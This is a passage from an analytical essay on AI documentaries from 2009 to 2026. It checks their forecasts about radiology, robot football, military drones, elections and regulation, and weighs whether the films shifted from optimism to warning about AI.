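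Part of the reason is that older populations need more scans. Radiologists also advise other doctors, monitor patients and carry out procedures, and the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. AI doesn't always save time, either. Curtis Langlotz of Stanford, quoted in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), says radiologists have to check which of a program's detections are real. Suppose ten of 1,000 scans show a disease, and a program flags nine of them along with five per cent of the healthy scans. The radiologist then has to check about 59 alerts to confirm nine cases.

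Ng's forecast, however, concerned people who do nothing but read images, and AI is getting closer to doing that work. *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026) describes a certificate the company Vara received in September, which allows its software to report on normal breast screening exams in 32 European countries without a radiologist looking at them directly. Most screening exams are normal, so this could eventually remove much of the routine work.

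The US Food and Drug Administration has given a "breakthrough" designation to a program from the company Aidoc that drafts reports on chest X-rays, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). The designation speeds up the agency's review but doesn't approve the product.

AI may affect beginning radiologists first. Wu (2026) argues in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* that doctors can't safely hand a task to a machine unless they know it well enough to notice the machine's mistakes. Radiologists traditionally gained that knowledge by reading thousands of ordinary scans, which AI will probably take over first.

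*Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) similarly warns that AI may be closing off entry to the profession. But the article's main figure, a shortage of about 600 people in the San Francisco Bay Area, counts the technologists who take the images, so it doesn't show whether hospitals will need people to read them. Someone who qualified in 2018 and works for 40 years will retire in 2058, so Ng's forecast has 32 years left.

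### Robots on the pitch and on the battlefield

The robot football forecast in *Lo and Behold* has an even later deadline than most of the others. The Verge's *Werner Herzog's internet doc Lo and Behold is a must-see* (2016) reports the prediction that robots will surpass professional players by 2050, while The A.V. Club's *Werner Herzog explores the future of sports* describes them defeating the world champions.

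The goal comes from RoboCup, an annual competition for robot teams, and Peter Attia MD's *And the 2050 World Cup champions are robots* quotes it in full. A team of fully autonomous humanoid robots must beat the latest World Cup winners under FIFA's official rules. Robot 8 would not be eligible because it is a cylinder on wheels and depends on cameras above the pitch.

RoboCup began in 1997, so more than half the time to its 2050 target has passed. In June 2025, four teams of humanoid robots played three-a-side football in Beijing without human control. The robots often fell over, and staff carried two of them off on stretchers. At the 2026 World Cup, Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot Atlas brought the referee the match ball at half-time when Brazil played Norway. This was impressive engineering, but Atlas didn't have to play against anyone. The robots will also have to be safe enough for the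 world champions to agree to a match, because a heavy machine could break a player's leg in an ordinary collision.

Military robots have advanced faster. In *Plug and Pray*, someone Cassady doesn't name describes a plan for combat robots and drones by 2030. The drone part came true early, with Ukraine alone building more than a million in 2024. That December, a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv using only drones and ground robots, though ground robots remain much less common.

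Most of these drones still have human pilots. When Ukraine attacked Russian airbases with 117 drones in June 2025, President Zelensky said that each had its own operator. That is still far from the weapons Stuart Russell fears, which one person could launch by the thousand. The technology is closer, however. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that forces in Libya had used drones that could attack without a data link to an operator, although it didn't establish that they had killed anyone that way.

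### Elections

Tim Urban, who writes the blog *Wait But Why*, tells Paine that lots of bad actors will try to manipulate the world with AI. He was right, but his example was poor. He says AI produced lots of fake news in the 2016 election, but people wrote nearly all of it, and Facebook's software helped to spread it.

Fakes have since become much easier to make. A few days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news video appeared to show the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She still won easily. The case confirms Urban's forecast that people would try this, but it also shows that the number of fakes is a poor measure of their effect.

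Persuasion by conversation may matter more. In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues had Americans discuss the 2024 election with a chatbot. One that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Paine's film, Jonathan Nolan calls elections a "marginal exercise", and a much smaller shift could decide a close race. But the participants had agreed to talk to the chatbot, and a campaign would first have to persuade voters to do the same.

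### "Almost no regulations"

Paine's closing caption, which describes AI as an industry "with almost no regulations", was a statement about 2018, not a forecast. It was roughly right about laws written specifically for AI, but it is now out of date in Europe. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models and restrict their access to the market. The Commission can also fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web (August 2026).

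The Act wouldn't have removed Paine's biggest worry, autonomous weapons, because it exempts systems used only for military purposes. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, which is too short to judge how strictly it will use them.

A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Industry leaders still disagree about how much more to do. Kanchwala quotes Hassabis as saying that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation", but also mentions a report that Hassabis expects a serious security incident within about two years unless companies and governments raise their standards.

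### Which kinds of forecast did well

Forecasts of what software would be able to do have held up best. The period Ferrucci gave for his prediction ended just as GPT-4 came out, and Kurzweil's date, which many people once found absurd, is now later than some experts' forecasts. Predictions that people would misuse the technology have also held up well, but they are easy to get right because a single case is enough to confirm them.

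Forecasts about jobs were the least accurate. Barrat and Hinton both assumed that a worker would become unnecessary once a machine could do the main task, overlooking the job's other tasks, the law and growing demand. Robotics has mostly progressed slowly too. Drones are the exception, probably because armies at war will pay for machines that often fail.

Eight forecasts are too few to establish any of this firmly. Someone who tossed a coin for each would get at least five right more than a third of the time. These eight were also selected for being clear enough to check, and two of them come from the same man.

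Estimates of Kurzweil's accuracy vary widely with the predictions chosen. In 2010 he graded 147 of his own predictions and counted 127 (86 per cent) as entirely or essentially correct. *Forbes* looked at 12 that he had made for 2009 and found one correct.

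## Whether the films moved from hope to warning

The claim that directors moved from presenting AI's future as a promise to presenting it as a danger holds only if the early films are mostly hopeful and the later ones clearly more worried. Kurzweil explains in 2009 how people will escape death, and Musk warns in 2018 of a dictator who never dies, but this contrast alone is little evidence of a wider shift.

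A warning can also be hopeful, because a director who warns about AI usually thinks that viewers can still change the outcome. It therefore helps to look at the remedy in each film as well as its mood.

| Film | Lead speaker's attitude | Main fear | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Transcendent Man* (2009) | Kurzweil: hopeful | Death, and for de Garis a war over AI | Merge with the machines |
| *Plug and Pray* (2010) | Weizenbaum: worried | People give up judgment and come to see themselves as machines | Individual responsibility, above all among scientists |
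| *Lo and Behold* (2016) | Herzog: mixed | Network failure, and cruelty online | None in particular |
| *Do You Trust This Computer?* (2018) | Musk: worried | Superintelligence, autonomous weapons and the abuse of data | Share AI widely and merge with it |
| *iHuman* (2019) | Schmidhuber: hopeful; Sutskever: worried | A few companies and states gain too much power | International rules |
| *We Need to Talk About A.I.* (2020) | No single lead; the experts disagree | Superintelligence, and whoever controls it | Public discussion |

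Choosing each film's lead speaker takes some judgment. Herzog counts as the lead in his own film because he narrates it, and Musk counts as the lead in Paine's because his proposed remedy dominates the ending.

If a hopeful lead scores 1, a worried one −1, and a mixed or divided film 0, the first three films average 0 and the last three about −0.33, a small move towards warning. Without *Transcendent Man*, however, the early average is −0.5, and the films become slightly more hopeful over time. Counting *iHuman* as worried, which Schei certainly was, lowers the late average to −0.67 and restores the decline. The trend is weak, because a decision about a single film can remove or restore it. If the films had come out in random order, the only hopeful one would still have had a one in six chance of coming first.

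### Kurzweil's smaller part

The best evidence for the shift is Kurzweil's smaller role. In 2009 he was the hero of a film whose portrayal of him was "unmistakably positive", as Shermer wrote on Skepticblog. In 2018 he was one of 26 people in the cast list for another film (Film Platform, 2018). The Nonfics reviewer was surprised at how little screen time Kurzweil got, and noted that he didn't present his latest ideas about the singularity.

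Kurzweil's proposal that people merge with AI stayed more prominent in these films than he did. Paine's film closes with it, but Musk is the one recommending it, and for a different reason. Kurzweil mostly presents merging as a way to live longer and think faster, while Musk presents it as a way to avoid being left behind. Kevin Warwick had already argued for merging as a defence in *Transcendent Man*, but only in a supporting role.

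The shift may also have looked bigger to the public than it was across the films themselves. *Plug and Pray*, which gave an early warning, had little publicity outside Germany, while *Transcendent Man* was promoted with a tour and television appearances. Musk later made *Do You Trust This Computer?* free to watch for a weekend. Someone who saw only the two most heavily promoted films would have seen Kurzweil's optimism followed by Musk's warning.

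### Warnings from the beginning

*Transcendent Man* was less hopeful than its reputation suggests. Besides de Garis, who warns of billions of deaths, Ptolemy included Chuck Missler, a born-again Christian broadcaster who says people now alive will see Armageddon. Shermer interprets Missler as agreeing with Kurzweil that there will be a second coming but disagreeing about who will come.

Shermer also found it a sad film, although Ptolemy clearly meant it to be uplifting. Shermer noticed how often Kurzweil returns to death, at his father's grave and among his father's papers. Rennie, in Scientific American, described the theme as the salvation or destruction of the human race, but Ptolemy treats the two possibilities very unequally, and he lets Kurzweil say that people resist his ideas because they feel "threatened".

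*Plug and Pray* premiered nine months after *Transcendent Man*. The crews worked in the same years, and both interviewed Kurzweil and Neil Gershenfeld. The state of AI was the same for both films, so the difference between them came from their directors. Ptolemy, who directed *Transcendent Man*, admired Kurzweil, and Schanze admired Weizenbaum, who had published his main argument in 1976, three decades before either director started filming.

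Three films from outside the group make an early age of optimism look even less likely.

*TechnoCalyps* (2006), a three-part Belgian film by Frank Theys, covers the hope that genetics, robotics, AI and nanotechnology will together free people from human limits, but its title combines "technology" with "apocalypse". Kurzweil and de Garis are both in it. Its list of speakers also includes Kirkpatrick Sale, a writer who once smashed a computer with a sledgehammer in front of an audience, and Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who killed three people in a bombing campaign against industrial society.

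Doug Wolens's *The Singularity* (2012) starts with Kurzweil and then brings in supporters and critics topic by topic. The speakers include Eliezer Yudkowsky, who appears in none of the other six films, so a documentary maker had interviewed one of the main people warning about superintelligence six years before Paine's film. Cassady calls the environmental writer Bill McKibben the "true anti-Kurzweil" of *The Singularity*. McKibben thinks transhumanists are immature and driven by an obsessive fear of death, and he would prefer less technology.

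Maxim Pozdorovkin's *The Truth About Killer Robots* (2018) is a warning, partly against films like Paine's. In Science & Film's *Maxim Pozdorovkin On The Truth About Killer Robots* (2018), he says the project began with an accident at a Volkswagen factory in Germany, where a robot killed a contractor who was setting it up. Press coverage invoked *The Terminator*. When Pozdorovkin visited, many workers weren't allowed to discuss the death, but they were glad to tell him how robots had changed their jobs.

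He concludes that the fear of a future superintelligence is a blind spot. He argues that engineers and owners tell most of the stories about AI, and that they worry about the one disaster that would also affect them, while automation takes away other people's skills and the dignity of their work. The argument explains well why certain fears get attention, but it doesn't show that those fears are mistaken, since rich people also worry about real dangers such as pandemics.

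These three films bring the sample to nine. Of the four that came out by 2012, one is hopeful, one is worried and two are mixed. Of the five from 2016 to 2020, none is hopeful, two are worried and three are mixed or divided. So the early films were not mostly hopeful, and the evidence that the genre became more worried is mainly one hopeful film in the first period and one extra worried film in the second.

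A different selection could remove even that difference, because directors kept making films about enthusiasts that are not among the six. Roy Cohen's *Machine of Human Dreams* (2016) is a portrait of Ben Goertzel and his long effort to build a thinking machine, and Greg Kohs's *AlphaGo* (2017) follows DeepMind's team with obvious sympathy.

### A change in what people feared

A rival account is that the fears changed in kind more than in degree. In *Plug and Pray*, Weizenbaum fears that people will lose their sense of what a human being is. In *Do You Trust This Computer?*, Musk fears that people will lose control of the machines. In *iHuman*, Schei fears that a few people will keep control and use it against everyone else.

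This fits those three films better than the story of hope and warning, since all three express worries and differ mainly in which ones. It works less well as a sequence. Warwick already feared losing control in 2009, and Pooley returned to superintelligence after Schei had mostly moved on to power. Pozdorovkin's complaint about dignity is close to Weizenbaum's, yet Pozdorovkin's film came out in the same year as Paine's. Even Paine's film spends more time on personal data and elections than on superintelligence.

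The films accumulated fears more than they moved from hope to warning. Later directors kept the older fears and added new ones, which may be why reviewers so often complained that Paine and Schei had tried to cover too much.

The remedies changed more consistently, from individual action to regulation. In the first two films, Kurzweil takes pills while he waits for nanobots, and Weizenbaum, according to Labocine, believes each person is responsible for promoting a more humanistic world. Schanze hoped that scientists would restrain themselves. By 2019, Schei's speakers were asking for international rules. Paine is a partial exception because his film ends with Musk's advice to merge with AI, although Paine himself wanted a ban on autonomous weapons and regulation of data and AGI.

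This change makes sense if the fears had also changed, since one person acting on conscience can do little about a company or state that collects everyone's data.

### Why it happened

Progress in AI, the obvious explanation for any shift, could have made films either more hopeful or more fearful. A program that beats a Go champion makes both Kurzweil's promises and Musk's warnings more believable. Progress probably made machines that outthink people seem close enough to justify a feature film. It can't explain *Plug and Pray*, because Schanze finished the film before deep learning took off.

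Public warnings from 2014 on are the explanation with the best direct evidence, at least for one film. Paine told The Pitt News that Stephen Hawking's warning led him to the subject. Hawking, Musk and Russell were also willing to say on camera that AI might end badly, and directors in 2009 had lacked famous or eminent people who would do so.

Paine's way of interviewing may have strengthened the effect. He recalls asking people, "Is there anything you'd be concerned about, or is this just hype?" They would admit to being a little concerned, and he would feel a shiver. Their answers are informative because most of them believed in the technology and had careers that depended on it. But almost anyone who thinks carefully about a powerful technology can name some concern, and surgeons' answers to the same question about surgery could also make an alarming film. To learn how worried his interviewees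 were, Paine also needed to ask how likely they thought the bad outcome was.

Paine and Schei had both started work well before the Cambridge Analytica reports, so data scandals supplied scenes more than they inspired the films. The scandal gave both directors a recent, concrete example of people using data for power, which the argument about superintelligence lacked.

Funders pushed the films both toward warning and away from it. Love the Work (2017) reports that the advertising agency for NetScout, which sponsored Herzog's film, planned from the start to show "how society crumbles without the connectivity of the internet". That fear suited a company that keeps networks running. Dave Arnold, the agency's creative director, told shots that the first idea was to portray the people who protect networks as something like superheroes. But NetScout's head of marketing also says he reined Herzog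 in when the film got too dark.

Valerie Veatch, who directed one of the 2026 documentaries, thinks funders generally favour hopeful films. In *Valerie Veatch Connects AI and Eugenics in 'Ghost in the Machine'*, she tells anlen and Cizek that "tech-negative" projects are hard to fund now that film distributors are technology companies. If she is right, funders can't have caused a move towards warning.

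Across the six films, the source of funding seems to have influenced tone more than the year of release did. European broadcasters and public funds backed *Plug and Pray* and *iHuman*, the two films most critical of the people who build AI, while private investors paid for *Transcendent Man*. Two films are too few to separate the effect of public money from the influence of two strong-willed directors. Festivals don't seem to have consistently preferred either hope or warning. Tribeca showed the hopeful *Transcendent Man*, and Amsterdam showed both that film and the more alarmed *iHuman*.

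### The documentaries of 2026

Two documentaries about AI premiered one day apart at the 2026 Sundance festival and contradicted each other. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, appears in both. In a piece written with Decca Muldowney, she said she liked one and was appalled by the other.

The film she disliked is *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell. Roher explains in Engadget's *The AI Doc's director was "scared shitless" by AI* that he started from fear, whereas Ptolemy had started from admiration for a book. Roher was about to become a father, and he asks his interviewees whether they would have a child now.

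As the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes the film (thezvi, in *Movie Review*), Roher first talks to people who think AI may kill everyone, including Yudkowsky, and panics. He then looks for optimists, who tell him that there has never been a better time to be born. The film next turns to critics of present harms, such as deepfakes and lost jobs, and then to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Roher ends by asking viewers to press their representatives for an international treaty.

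Roher's film moves from warning to hope, the reverse of the supposed history, and then returns to warning. One of his optimists, Peter Diamandis, also appeared in *Transcendent Man*. The optimists' case has become less substantial since then. Kurzweil offered dates and calculations that people could check, while the case in Roher's film, by Mowshowitz's account, amounts to saying that technology has been good for people before. Mowshowitz isn't a neutral judge, since he takes the danger of extinction very seriously.

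Some of the warnings have hardly changed. One of Roher's speakers compares people to ants whose hill is in the way of a highway. Musk had used much the same image in Paine's film, and Sutskever in Schei's. The comparison has probably lasted because viewers understand it quickly, but it doesn't explain why anyone would build a machine that cares as little about us as we do about ants.

Roher's film also keeps the wide cast of earlier documentaries. Tristan Harris, who appears in the film and co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, counts 40 voices in it on the center's podcast. Over 104 minutes, that is an average of 2.6 minutes each, slightly less than Paine gave his speakers. In *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*, Muldowney and Bender (2026) complain that Roher believes whoever he has just talked to and doesn't challenge bold claims, such as the idea that AI can uncover the patterns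 of the entire universe. Mowshowitz sees the same habit but considers it a strength because Roher doesn't hide it. Tallerico wanted more about class and wealth, because the people who control AI may not share its benefits.

Harris's organisation, the Center for Humane Technology, gives more weight to that subject. Its page *The AI Doc*, for people who have just seen the film, lists seven principles. They cover testing, liability, work, data, international limits and the balance of power, and one bars companies from designing AI to mimic humanity. Weizenbaum might have written that rule after watching people confide in ELIZA. None of the principles mentions extinction or a machine that people can't stop, so the list mostly addresses Schei's fears rather than Yudkowsky's.

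Veatch's *Ghost in the Machine*, the film Bender preferred, rejects both the promise of superintelligence and the fear of it. Veatch had joined a group of artists testing Sora, OpenAI's video generator. She found that it produced racial stereotypes and undressed women without being prompted to, and that OpenAI didn't want to hear about it. She then interviewed nearly 40 people over Zoom and paid for most of the film herself.

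Adams (2026) outlines her historical argument in *"Ghost in the Machine" Is a Documentary*. Karl Pearson, who developed statistical methods that machine learning still uses, was a eugenicist. William Shockley, who brought the silicon industry to Silicon Valley, was also a eugenicist and proposed paying people to be sterilised. John McCarthy and his colleagues chose the name "artificial intelligence" partly to attract money for their research.

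The history is important, but it proves less than Veatch wants it to. Medical researchers use Pearson's methods to test drugs, and his racism doesn't invalidate those tests. The history is more relevant to the idea that minds can be ranked on a single scale, which people often assume when they discuss superintelligence. Veatch calls it "a lie" that a computer can think and will replace humanity, but those are two claims that need separate evidence. The film also dismisses AI as a marketing slogan, which already looks out of date because language models now do much of what David Ferrucci forecast in 2018.

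Veatch's argument about power is stronger. She includes Kenyan workers who label data and moderate disturbing material, and people like them are missing from the six earlier films. In POV Magazine's *Valerie Veatch on Ghost in the Machine and Doing the Cringe*, she said that the story of superintelligence weakens people's sense that they can act. Pozdorovkin made much the same objection in 2018, so the dispute over whether to fear the machines or the people selling them has lasted at least eight years.

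The funding of the two films partly supports Veatch's complaint. Focus Features, owned by Universal, bought *The AI Doc* more than a year before its premiere. *Ghost in the Machine* had no such backer, and *Independent Lens*, a series on American public television, acquired it in March 2026. But *The AI Doc* isn't an advertisement for the industry, so a large distributor will evidently pay for a warning if the film also presents the views of the optimists and the chief executives.

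Roher was still frightened in October, when he appeared on Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026) with Harris after a series of AI-driven hacks. Harris thinks fear could be part of the remedy. Companies and countries race because each is afraid of losing to the others, and he expects that to change once they are more afraid of everyone losing.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company rates being beaten by its rival at −5 and a catastrophe for everyone at −10, and believes the catastrophe will come only if both of them race. If the rival is racing, the company does better to stop. But if the rival has stopped, the company could race alone and win. Enough fear would make both want a treaty, but they would still need inspectors to make sure nobody broke it.
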